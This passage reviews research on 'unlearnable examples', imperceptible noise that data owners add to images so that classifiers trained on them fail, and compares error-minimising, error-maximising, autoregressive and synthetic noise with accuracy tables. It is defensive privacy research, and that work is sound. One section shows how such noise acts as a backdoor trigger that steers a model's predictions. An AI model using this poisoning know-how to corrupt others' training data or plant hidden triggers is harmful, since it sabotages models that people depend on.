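A model still works when each training image gets its own random noise. The other five combinations all ruin it, and the two that use error-minimising noise leave the highest accuracy of the five. Recent measurements agree. Zhu and colleagues got 24.17% accuracy with error-minimising noise and 11.21% with Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising method, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports 18.47% for error-minimising noise. If final accuracy on a ResNet-18 were all that mattered, a data owner would do better with error-maximising noise, or even with ten random patterns.

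But the owner can't choose the trainer's network, and error-minimising noise works on a wider range of them. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple three-layer network, which reaches 62.12% accuracy on clean images. Error-maximising noise lowered this only to 61.03%, while error-minimising noise lowered it to 28.54%. *Better Safe Than Sorry* found class-wise random noise ineffective against DenseNet-121, a network with many more connections between layers, in tests that limited the total size of the noise instead of the change to each pixel. Huang and colleagues' class-wise error-minimising noise lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network to 14.71%.

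### Stopping early

Early stopping is a routine part of training. After each epoch, the trainer measures the model's accuracy on held-out images, and at the end keeps the version that scored best. Careful trainers do this even when they don't suspect that anyone has tampered with the data, so noise that takes effect only in later epochs fails against them.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, measured how much this matters for 25 kinds of noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on each for 100 epochs and recorded its highest and final clean test accuracy.

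| Noise | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one pattern per class | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Error-maximising, one pattern per image, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Four random coloured squares per class | 24.51% | 11.45% |

Error-maximising noise gives the lowest final accuracy in this table, but a trainer who stopped at epoch 8 would have a model seven times as accurate as the final one. Early stopping recovers much less accuracy with error-minimising noise. Accuracy then peaks at about 33%, which few people would accept from a ten-class classifier. These peaks are still higher than the 23% ceiling in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so their claim that the noise remains effective throughout training is a little too strong.

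Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the sooner the training loss fell below 0.5, the lower the peak accuracy tended to be. Once the network can classify the images by their noise, its loss is low and it has little left to learn from the pictures. Error-minimising noise starts with an advantage because the owner chose it to make the loss low.

The coloured squares are quick to learn even though no optimisation goes into making them. To make one, the program divides the image into quarters and shifts each quarter by a random colour, within 8/255. A ResNet-18's small filters can very easily detect a block of uniform colour. These squares beat error-minimising noise on both measures, and an owner could make them in seconds. However, they are slightly visible, and a trainer can remove them with a simple projection. Class-wise patterns in general share this second weakness, which a later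 section covers.

Early stopping only works if the images used to measure accuracy are clean. This requirement protects some owners, because images from the same scraped collection as the training data may carry the noise too. Accuracy on them would then rise as the network learned the noise, and the trainer would keep a version that had learned it.

### Error-maximising noise with more steps

Fowl and colleagues make adversarial examples in the usual way. They train a network on clean images, freeze it, and change each training image to raise that network's loss, keeping the correct labels. Their method differs from Huang and colleagues' version mainly in taking 250 steps instead of 20.

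The extra steps greatly reduce accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on the images gets 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made a version with only 10 steps, which left accuracy at 61.84%. Fowl and colleagues also applied random image changes while computing the noise, but in a test with a different optimiser, leaving these out only raised accuracy from 6.17% to 6.96%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the extra steps.

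The images' ability to fool networks doesn't fully explain why more steps help. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried an attack that also shifts colours and warps the image slightly. Its images fooled four ordinary networks 91% of the time on average, about as often as images from the 250-step method. But a network trained on them reached 80% accuracy on clean images, compared with 8.15% for one trained on the 250-step images.

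As with Feng and colleagues' handwritten digits, accuracy below the level of guessing means that the network has learned something wrong. Fowl and colleagues worked out that it learns to attach the wrong labels to features. Suppose the noise pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat". The altered picture now contains cat features that a network can detect, although a person still sees only a dog. Because the label is still "dog", a network trained on many such pictures learns to classify those cat features as "dog", and so it classifies a clean picture of a cat as "dog" too. In their experiments, the trained networks confused the same classes that the noise had paired.

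They checked this by giving each altered image the label that the frozen network assigned to it ("cat" for the altered dogs). Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the altered images had contained plenty of useful information but had the wrong labels for it. A trainer can't easily relabel the images this way, because that requires the frozen network and so, in practice, the clean images that the owner is withholding.

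Repetition within a class matters here too, although each image has its own noise pattern. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, noise that raised the loss in any direction left 36.63% accuracy, compared with 66.56% for clean images. Fowl and colleagues then assigned each class a fixed wrong class and pushed all its images towards that one, which reduced accuracy to 1.45%. They suspect that the first version moved images into a small number of classes, so the noise did little to help the network tell labels apart. With fixed targets, the noise gave all hen images the features of ostriches, for example, and the network could use these features to recognise "hen".

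They also repeated Huang and colleagues' face recognition test, in which 50 people protect their photos. Recognition of those people fell to 8%, compared with 16% for error-minimising noise and 86% without protection.

### Lowering the loss is not enough

*Better Safe Than Sorry* has a simple mathematical model that helps explain why raising the loss and lowering it can both protect images. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature and many weak ones. Every feature points towards the correct class on average. A weak feature has an average value of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other, with a lot of random variation around that average. The added noise can shift each weak feature by $2\eta$.

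Error-maximising noise shifts every weak feature past zero until the feature points just as strongly to the wrong class. The best classifier for the altered data then gives the weak features weights with the wrong sign, which is a serious mistake on clean data. Error-minimising noise instead triples the weak features, so the best classifier for that data gives them too much weight, but with the right sign.

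The paper proves that the error-maximising shift always does more harm than the error-minimising one. For example, with the paper's values of $\eta = 0.01$ and a standard deviation of 1 for the random variation, and assuming 10,000 weak features, a classifier fitted to clean data gets 92% of clean examples right. Its accuracy falls to 90% after the error-minimising shift and to 50%, which is chance level, after the error-maximising shift.

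Real images behave similarly when the noise comes from a network that has finished training. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, sample-wise noise that pushed such a network towards a wrong answer left 15.70% accuracy. Noise that pushed it towards the right answer, also sample-wise, is error-minimising by definition, but it protected the data poorly, leaving 61.35% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues' sample-wise noise leaves test accuracy at about 20%, probably because their surrogate is barely trained. A fully trained network has learned what cats look like, so changes that lower its loss tend to exaggerate real features of cats, and a model trained on the altered images learns something useful. The surrogate in the alternating loop has learned very little about cats, so noise can lower its loss with patterns that clean cat images don't have. The weak surrogate is therefore probably essential to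 the sample-wise form.

It matters much less for class-wise noise. The same paper's class-wise patterns, computed on an already trained network to lower its loss, left only 13.58% accuracy. Random patterns also work when every image in a class shares one, so the content of a shared pattern can't matter much for final accuracy.

### Noise as a backdoor trigger

If a network has learned to associate a class's noise pattern with that class, adding the pattern to a clean image should change the network's prediction, as a backdoor trigger would. Huang and colleagues tested this with all three types of class-wise noise. They trained ResNet-18 models, adding noise to anywhere from none to all of the training images. They then added the pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class to each clean test image and counted how often the model predicted that class.

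Error-maximising noise was a very effective trigger. With noise on only 20% of the training images, it changed the model's answer to the chosen class more than 75% of the time. Random and error-minimising noise had to be on at least 80% of the training images to do as well.

Huang and colleagues suggest that error-maximising noise makes images hard to classify, so the network has to rely more on the noise to fit them. Random and error-minimising noise don't make images harder to classify. A network that has learned to recognise cats from the clean part of the training set can probably classify most of the noised cats too, so learning the noise pattern would barely lower its loss.

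The paper takes the result as evidence that its method differs from a backdoor attack, which is true when few images carry the noise. When most or all of them do, as in the experiments with the most impressive results, error-minimising patterns can also serve as triggers, and anyone who has the ten patterns could steer the model's predictions.

### What the network learns before it fails

A network with low accuracy may still have learned something about the images. A ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into class scores. The features could be good even if the last layer uses them badly.

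In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on noised images and saving a copy after every epoch. For each copy, they froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set. If the network had learned useful features from the noised images, the new layer should be able to use them.

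For comparison, they did the same with an untrained network. Its features are random mixtures of pixel values, but they still contain some information, and the new last layer scored 35.97% using them. The table gives the best result from any saved copy.

| Noise on the training images | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
| Error-maximising, one pattern per image | 69.99% |
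| Random, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 34.09% |

Before retraining, class-wise random noise reduced accuracy to 10.03%, compared with 14.49% for class-wise error-minimising noise. With a new last layer, error-minimising noise gave the better protection, with accuracy more than 30 percentage points lower than for random noise. Training on images with class-wise error-minimising noise produced slightly worse features than those of an untrained network.

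The 66.79% for class-wise random noise comes from an early copy of the network. The network learned real features during the first epochs, but the random patterns had mostly overwritten them by the end of training. The figure is almost identical to the 66.58% peak in the early-stopping experiment, so retraining the last layer gains little over stopping training in time. Under error-maximising noise, the features kept improving while accuracy stayed very low, and the final copy still reached nearly 70% once its last layer was retrained. Error-minimising noise mostly prevents the network from learning real features.

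This is the best evidence for Huang and colleagues' original idea that a model learns almost nothing from images that give it almost no loss. Li, Xu and colleagues measured this more directly and found that the weights of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch move much less on error-minimising data than on clean data.

Retraining the last layer is more useful for testing the noise than for getting around it, because a trainer with 5,000 clean images could train the whole network on them, which gave Fowl and colleagues 82.30% accuracy. The test matters to an owner who cares about privacy as well as the model's accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a model with low accuracy may still contain usable information about the original photos.

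The advantage of error-minimising noise in this test also depends on the data and the network. With CIFAR-100, the pattern was similar to before: a new last layer got 47.41% after class-wise random noise and 10.32% after class-wise error-minimising noise. With SVHN, a collection of photos of house numbers, random noise did nearly as well as error-minimising noise (27.35% and 22.48%), and both results were below the 32.05% for an untrained network.

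The protection was weaker against a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them with each other. The untrained network scored 37.40% on CIFAR-10 with a new last layer. After training on images with error-minimising noise, it scored 44.90% with class-wise noise and 49.57% with sample-wise noise, so it had still learned something useful from the protected images.

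## Why models learn the noise instead of the images

A network trained on images with error-minimising noise learns features barely more useful than those of an untrained network, as the experiment with a new last layer showed. Researchers disagree about why. The original explanation is that the noise leaves nothing to learn. The most popular explanation since then is that the noise acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean data. Two proposals from 2026 are that the trained network behaves more like a linear model, and that its features for clean and noised images have less in common. The shortcut explanation has the strongest evidence, though not in the simple form first proposed.

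### The zero-gradient account

Huang and colleagues started from the fact that an example with almost no loss has almost no gradient. The formula for cross-entropy shows why. If $s_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability it assigns to that class, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - [k=y]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. A network that gives each of ten classes 10% has a derivative of −0.9 for the correct score. At 99% on the correct class, the derivative is −0.01, which is ninety times smaller. The gradient for every weight contains these numbers as factors, so it normally shrinks with them.

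However, the low loss was measured on the surrogate. The trainer's network starts from its own random weights, so its loss on a noised image is at first about 2.30, the same as guessing, and its gradient is large. The network has to learn something before its loss can approach zero, and the zero-gradient account doesn't explain what it learns.

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on noised CIFAR-10 images and measured how similar the gradients of the same batches were with and without the noise. A similarity of 1 means that both gradients would move the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. For error-minimising noise, the similarity was 0.649 before training, fell to −0.117 in the first epoch, and stayed close to zero from the fifth epoch on. Noised images therefore initially move the weights in much the same direction as clean ones, but this stops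 almost immediately. For Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising noise, the similarity stayed above 0.9 for three epochs, which fits the higher accuracy that networks reach early in training on that noise.

Two results from the previous section also show that a low loss on the surrogate is neither sufficient nor necessary for noise to make data unlearnable. Noise that lowered the loss of a fully trained network still left accuracy at 61.35%, while error-maximising noise, which raises the surrogate's loss, reduced accuracy to 6.25%.

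The most direct evidence for the account is that the weights moved little when Li, Xu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on this data. But we would expect the same if the network quickly learned to classify the images by their noise and then had no loss left to reduce. They also found that the weights of a pretrained network move about as much on noised images as on clean ones. The size of the gradient therefore depends on what the network has already learned, not only on the noise.

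Huang and colleagues explain class-wise noise as a direct cue to the label, which the network learns because this reduces the training error. They add that clean test images lack this noise, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. They see no such explicit link to the label in sample-wise noise, because every image gets a different pattern. In that case, they think the network ignores the images because their loss is low.

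### Sorting the noise with a weighted sum

Yu and colleagues found that sample-wise noise is linked to the label after all. They had noticed that methods with very different aims, including minimising and maximising the loss, all produced effective noise, and looked for what the results had in common.

They trained a linear model to predict each training image's label from the noise added to that image, without the image itself. A linear model computes each class score as a weighted sum of its inputs, here the 3,072 noise values. They also tried a two-layer network. The table shows how much of its training data each model classified correctly.

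| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Feng and colleagues' noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximising noise, any wrong class | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Error-maximising noise, chosen wrong class | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The linear model classifies the error-minimising noise perfectly but gets only half of the clean images right. Memorisation can't explain the perfect score. With two classes and random labels, a weighted sum of 3,072 values can typically fit only about 6,000 examples, and there are 50,000 here.

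The surrogates in these methods use ReLU, a function between the layers that makes a network piecewise linear, so ReLU might have caused the result. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function in the surrogates for error-minimising and error-maximising noise. Linear models still fitted the new noise with 92.7% to 100% accuracy.

Researchers concluded that the noise is a shortcut. The term comes from research on mistakes networks make with ordinary data. For example, a classifier may fail to recognise a cow when there is no grass in the picture, because it has learned to use the grass. Unlike grass, error-minimising noise is invisible and lies on top of the features the network is supposed to learn.

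In the shortcut explanation, the network first learns the noise because it is the easiest feature that predicts the label. The zero-gradient account leaves out this step. The loss then falls close to zero and the gradient shrinks, so the network learns little about cats. On this reading, Huang and colleagues were right that learning stops because the loss is close to zero, but wrong about how sample-wise noise makes that happen.

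### Strong noise without any optimisation

The separability test shows only a correlation, so effective noise might be easy to sort but work for some other reason. Yu and colleagues therefore made noise designed only to be easy to sort and checked whether it protected the images.

Their program never looks at a photo or a neural network. It works as follows:

1. It assigns each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube.
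2. For each image, it draws a random point near the corner for the image's class. With the settings for CIFAR-10, the point's coordinates form a grid of five by five values.
3. It enlarges each value into a block of 8 by 8 pixels and crops the result to the size of the image.
4. It scales the pattern down and adds it to the image.

Each image gets its own pattern, but the patterns for one class cluster around the same corner. The bound limits the total size of the noise to a typical change of 6/255 per value. Individual values can change by more than 8/255, so the comparison with error-minimising noise isn't exact.

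A ResNet-18 trained on these images got 13.54% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise. Accuracy was low from the start of training, so early stopping wouldn't have helped. The synthetic noise also reduced accuracy to 8.0% on house numbers, 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. In the face recognition test with 50 protected people, it reduced recognition of those people to 13.6%, compared with 16% for error-minimising noise. Liu and colleagues later found the two kinds about equally effective on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 23.92% for synthetic noise and 24.82% for error-minimising noise.

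Making the synthetic noise took less than three seconds on one processor core. Yu and colleagues needed a graphics processor to make error-minimising noise in about an hour for CIFAR-10 and almost eight hours for the ImageNet images. If an owner only needs a model to fail when it is trained from scratch, the surrogate and the alternating loop seem unnecessary.

Yu and colleagues describe their result as proof that linear separability is sufficient to make data unlearnable, but one of their experiments contradicts this. They left out the third step and gave every pixel its own value, so the noise had no blocks. The noise still came from the same procedure, which makes classes easy to separate, but networks trained with it reached high accuracy on clean images.

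The cause is probably the routine random cropping and flipping used during training in that experiment. A typical crop shifts the picture by up to four pixels. If a pattern has an independent value at every pixel, shifting it by one pixel reduces its match with the original to chance. But if the pattern is made of 8 by 8 blocks, $(6/8)^2$ of the pixels, or 56%, still have their original value after a shift of two pixels both horizontally and vertically. Yu and colleagues give the related reason that neighbouring pixels resemble each other in natural images, as they do within the blocks.

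That can't be the full explanation either. Class-wise random noise has no blocks, but it still ruined a network in Huang and colleagues' experiment after about fifteen epochs, even though training also shifted and flipped the images. A network can apparently learn a fine-grained pattern despite the shifts if every image in the class has the same one, but not so easily if the pattern also varies from image to image. So it isn't enough for the noise to be easy for a weighted sum to sort. The noise must also stay recognisable to the trainer's network after any changes the trainer makes to the images.

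### Noise that a weighted sum can't sort

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the opposite claim, that effective noise has to be linearly separable. Their counterexample is autoregressive noise, which they had developed in earlier work. In this noise, each value is a weighted sum of the values just before it. Every class has its own weights, and each image starts from different random values, so the patterns in one class share a rule but may look nothing alike.

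A row of four pixels shows why this defeats a linear model. Suppose that in class A every value equals the one before it, and in class B every value is the negative of the one before it. The first value is +1 or −1 at random. The possible rows are then:

- Class A: (+1, +1, +1, +1) or (−1, −1, −1, −1)
- Class B: (+1, −1, +1, −1) or (−1, +1, −1, +1)

Each class contains a pattern and its exact negative. A weighted sum that is positive for one is negative for the other, so no choice of weights gives a boundary with both class A patterns on one side and both class B patterns on the other. But subtracting neighbouring pixels separates the classes, because the difference is always zero in class A and never in class B. The filters of a convolutional network such as ResNet-18 can do this subtraction.

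Noise does not have to be linearly separable to protect a dataset. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test, a linear model reached only 39.58% training accuracy on real autoregressive noise, lower than its 53.88% on clean images, and again reached 100% on error-minimising noise. Yet autoregressive noise protects CIFAR-10 well. Zhu and colleagues measured 17.41% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise, compared with 24.17% for error-minimising noise.

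Zhu and colleagues write that error-maximising noise is also hard to separate, nearly as hard as clean images. This conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues, who measured 91.5% to 100%, and of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who reported 100%. The evidence for the autoregressive case is firmer.

The counterexample disproves the claim about linear separability but not the broader idea of a shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues trained a three-layer network without sliding filters on the autoregressive images, it got 62.02%, practically the same as its 62.12% on clean data. The noise is disastrous for a ResNet-18 but barely affects this network, because it can't detect the rule that generates the noise. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, fell only from 80.68% to 73.33%.

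Whether a feature works as a shortcut depends on the network as well as the data. Error-minimising noise is simple enough that a weighted sum can sort it by class, which may partly explain why it works on such a wide range of networks.

### Swapping the noise between images

If a network has learned the noise instead of the picture, its answers should follow the noise when the two disagree. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding the noise made for one training image to a different, randomly chosen image and counting how often trained networks gave the noise's label.

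A network trained on autoregressive noise predicted the class that matched the noise 99.52% of the time, even when the noise was added to a clean test image. For Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise on training images, the figure was 94.10%. Liu and colleagues also report relatively high figures for error-minimising noise. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing only the noise changed the prediction. They agree with Huang and colleagues' backdoor test, in which class-wise patterns steered the predictions once most of the training images carried them.

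Robust error-minimising noise, a version designed to withstand adversarial training, is an exception. It determined the network's prediction only about 18% of the time, even though it protects CIFAR-10 about as well as the original noise and a linear model can separate it by class. A network trained on it probably relies on some combination of the noise and the image, which the swap destroys. The shortcut explanation fits the original error-minimising noise well but may not apply equally to all its variants.

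### Whether the noise makes networks linear

Extending Yu and colleagues' finding, Liu and colleagues propose that the noise makes a deep network behave like a linear one, which would limit what it can learn about images. They based their 41-second method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), on this idea.

PIL first trains its surrogate, a linear classifier $f$, on clean images. It then freezes $f$ and computes noise $\delta$ for each image in 30 signed-gradient steps, with the usual bound of 8/255. The steps minimise

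$$0.9\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big) + 0.1\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy when $f$ is given only the noise, so it favours noise that $f$ classifies correctly. The second term measures how far $f$'s prediction for $x-\delta$ is from uniform across the classes, so it favours noise that hides the picture's content from $f$. The owner publishes $x-\delta$, subtracting the noise instead of adding it.

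PIL subtracts the noise $\delta$ from the image $x$. Because the linear surrogate $f$ computes weighted sums with no constant added, $f(x-\delta) = f(x) - f(\delta)$. The noise scores highly for the correct class, so subtracting it lowers the surrogate's score for that class. For the surrogate, PIL is thus closer to error-maximising noise than to error-minimising noise. The new network can still learn that the subtracted pattern goes with the label, since the pattern is on every training image of that class.

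A ResNet-18 trained on PIL images reached only 12.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues also removed each term in turn. Without the second term, which hides the picture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.12%, so that term contributes little under ordinary training. Without the first term, which makes the noise predict the label, accuracy was 90.71% and the protection had disappeared. This causal test supports the shortcut explanation, that the noise protects the images only if it predicts the label.

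The evidence for linearity is weaker. Liu and colleagues estimate how linear a trained network is from its vulnerability to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel of a test image by one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient gives this direction reliably only near the original image. In a more linear network, the direction stays right over a longer distance, so a single step does more damage. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network.

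One ResNet-18 was trained on a half-clean, half-noised training set and another on clean images only, and both were then attacked. The table shows the results for a step of 1/255.

| Training images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with PIL noise | 89.73% | 45.33% | 44.40 points |
| Clean only (comparison for PIL) | 87.69% | 59.69% | 28.00 points |
| Half with error-minimising noise | 89.45% | 49.18% | 40.27 points |
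| Clean only (comparison for error-minimising noise) | 88.59% | 61.69% | 26.90 points |

PIL increased the drop by 16.4 points and error-minimising noise increased it by 13.4. All eight kinds of noise increased it at every step size, by between 1.2 and 25.4 points. The effect is less regular when fewer images carry noise. For example, with Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise on 20% of the images, the drop was 28.12 points, smaller than the 31.19 points in the clean comparison.

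These results show that the noise makes networks more fragile, but a network can be fragile without being linear. The shortcut explanation predicts the same drops, because a network that has learned to classify images by changes of a few brightness levels will be sensitive to other changes of that size.

A linear model can't classify autoregressive noise, so a network that uses it must be computing something non-linear. Yet this noise increased the drop under FGSM by 25.15 points, the second-largest increase of the eight. If FGSM measured linearity, the least linear noise in the comparison would be unlikely to rank so high.

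The networks in this test were also about 90% accurate, because half of their training images were clean. They had learned to recognise the pictures, so the test provides little evidence about why a fully noised training set prevents networks from learning to do so.

Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly the class scores of a network trained entirely on PIL images respond to small changes of the input in different directions. On average over the 10,000 clean test images, the strongest response was 72.76, compared with 69.03 for a network trained on clean data, and the weakest was 0.799, compared with 0.334. These averages again measure sensitivity, and they don't show whether the network responds in the same way to every image, as a linear network would.

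### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues begin by observing that, on CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise lowers a linear classifier's clean test accuracy by only about 7 points, but lowers a ResNet-18's by about 70. This is puzzling if the noise is a linear shortcut, because it should then affect the linear classifier most.

| Network | Trained on clean images | Trained with error-minimising noise |
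|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 39.13% | 32.09% |
| Two layers | 56.15% | 32.50% |
| Three layers | 62.41% | 29.63% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% |
| VGG-11 | 91.44% | 26.34% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% |

Shallow networks do lose less accuracy, but mainly because they start with less. All six models end up between 24% and 33%. The linear classifier may also keep some accuracy because each training step changes its weights by multiples of the training images, so the weights always contain some trace of the pictures. The smaller loss in shallow networks is a fair objection to the idea that linear separability explains everything, but it is only weak evidence against shortcuts in general.

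Zhu and colleagues argue that noise protects images by lowering the mutual information between a trained network's features for a clean image and its features for the noised version of the same image. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The two sets of features should be closely related if the network responds mainly to the picture, and much less so if it responds mainly to the noise.

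Mutual information is very hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions. The estimates therefore come from reducing the features to single numbers along random directions, estimating the mutual information of those numbers, and averaging over 2,000 such reductions. Four estimators gave different values but similar trends.

The estimated mutual information is 0.7122 for clean training data, 0.6400 with error-minimising noise, 0.5622 with autoregressive noise and 0.4969 with the paper's own noise. Across ten kinds of noise, those that lower mutual information more also tend to lower accuracy more. The rank correlation is 0.78, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

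This correlation is over only ten points, and two of them account for much of it. One is random noise, which barely lowers accuracy, and the other is the noise that Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. Without these two, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.57, which could easily be chance with eight points. The drops in mutual information and accuracy also don't match well in size. Random noise lowers mutual information by 0.0375, about half as much as error-minimising noise does, but it lowers the network's accuracy by 0.34 points instead of 70.

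Under assumptions about the distribution of the features, Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error on clean images. This limit rises as mutual information falls, but a higher limit only allows more errors and doesn't guarantee them.

They used the theory to design a new kind of noise, called Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE). Since mutual information is too hard to minimise directly, they proved that reducing the spread of the noised features within each class lowers an upper limit on it. For each image $j$ in a batch, with features $g_j$, the main part of their loss is

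$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{y_k\neq y_j} e^{\,g_j\cdot g_k/\tau}}{\sum_{y_k= y_j} e^{\,g_j\cdot g_k/\tau}}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The product $g_j\cdot g_k$ is large when two images have similar features. The loss is therefore small when images with the same label have similar features and images with different labels don't. The program keeps Huang and colleagues' alternating loop but updates the noise with this new loss. The computation takes about 3.6 hours for CIFAR-10, roughly one and a half times as long as for error-minimising noise.

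MI-UE reduces a ResNet-18 to 9.95% on CIFAR-10 and 1.17% on CIFAR-100, which is the level of guessing on both. It is also the strongest of the nine methods that Zhu and colleagues tried on shallow networks, leaving a three-layer network at 14.16%. (It holds up better than most under adversarial training too.)

The success of MI-UE doesn't confirm the mutual information theory behind it. Its loss makes noised images with the same label look alike to the network and different from all others, which amounts to creating a shortcut. Someone could have chosen the same loss to make the label easier to learn from the noise, without considering mutual information.

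Zhu and colleagues came closer to a causal test by adding a penalty on mutual information to existing methods. With the penalty, accuracy under error-minimising noise fell from 24.17% to 15.62%, and mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336. This is an intervention, like Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise and Liu and colleagues' removal of the label term, whereas the rank correlation and the FGSM drops are only correlational evidence. But the penalty changes the whole noise pattern, so it may also have strengthened the link between noise and label, which they didn't hold fixed.

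One of the paper's measurements is hard to reconcile with the idea that the noise protects data by lowering mutual information. Under adversarial training, a countermeasure that stops a network from relying on small patterns, error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.0731, almost the same as under ordinary training (0.0722). But the network still reached 84.57% accuracy on clean images, compared with 85.10% for clean training data, so the noise gave almost no protection.

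## How much of the data must carry the noise

Most of the experiments so far put noise on every training image. But someone protecting their own photos controls only a tiny part of a scraped dataset, and most of the rest will be clean. The noise then does little harm to the model as a whole. It can still stop the model from recognising one person or class, as long as the trainer has no clean examples of that person or class.

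### Noise on every image

Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to generate noise for four datasets and trained four networks on each dataset. Each cell gives two percent accuracies on clean test images, the first after training on clean images and the second after training on noised ones.

| Dataset | Noise | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Class-wise | 95.29 → 23.44 | 95.98 → 9.05 | 96.25 → 8.94 | 96.36 → 9.10 |
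| House numbers (SVHN) | Sample-wise | 95.38 → 35.91 | 96.02 → 8.22 | 95.97 → 7.66 | 96.37 → 10.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-wise | 91.57 → 16.93 | 94.95 → 16.42 | 94.37 → 13.45 | 95.12 → 14.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sample-wise | 91.27 → 29.00 | 94.77 → 19.93 | 94.42 → 18.89 | 95.04 → 20.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-wise | 67.89 → 7.13 | 70.50 → 3.95 | 70.48 → 3.80 | 74.51 → 4.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sample-wise | 67.67 → 17.71 | 70.96 → 14.81 | 71.32 → 12.19 | 74.15 → 13.71 |
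| ImageNet, 100 classes | Class-wise | 71.38 → 2.30 | 76.52 → 2.70 | 79.68 → 2.70 | 80.52 → 3.28 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Sample-wise | 48.66 → 11.38 | 60.42 → 12.20 | 61.58 → 11.12 | 63.76 → 15.44 |

Random guessing gets about 10% accuracy on the first two datasets and 1% on the other two, so class-wise noise brings most of these networks close to guessing. Sample-wise noise is clearly weaker when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with it still reaches 14.81%, almost four times the figure for class-wise noise.

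The noise bound for the ImageNet rows was 16/255, twice the usual one. To save time, Huang and colleagues also used only a fifth of the images in the sample-wise ImageNet test, which is probably why the clean accuracies in that row are lower.

The noise works on networks other than the one that produced it. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 do about as badly as ResNet-18, and slightly worse with class-wise noise on CIFAR-10. VGG-11, which has no skip connections, reaches the highest accuracy under sample-wise noise on three of the four datasets. All four networks are convolutional, so the table doesn't cover other designs such as the vision transformer, which learned more from noised images in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test.

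### Noise on some of the images

To simulate only some people protecting their photos, Huang and colleagues added noise to a random share of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture. They then trained a second ResNet-18 on only the remaining clean images. The difference between the two networks shows how much the first gained from the protected images.

| Share of images with noise | Mixture, class-wise noise | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Clean images alone |
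|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.24% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 92.99% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.10% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 87.23% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 16.42% | 19.93% | – |

Nearly all of the damage comes as the share of images with noise rises from 80% to 100%. With noise on 40% of the images, the model loses about two percentage points of accuracy. At 80%, its error rate is 13%, compared with 5% for a model trained on clean data, but it's still a good enough classifier for a company to keep.

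Most of that loss comes from having fewer clean images, not from the noise. If the owners of the 40,000 protected images had never posted them, the trainer would have had only the 10,000 clean images, and the model would have reached 84.30% accuracy. With the protected images posted and class-wise noise added to them, it reached 87.23%. For the owners, adding the noise was therefore almost as good as keeping the images offline.

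In the other rows, going from 10,000 to 20,000 clean images raised accuracy by 5.47 points, while the 40,000 protected images raised it by 2.93. On a straight-line estimate, the protected images helped as much as about 5,400 clean ones, so each was worth roughly an eighth of a clean image. The true value is probably lower, because the first few thousand extra images usually help more than the next few thousand.

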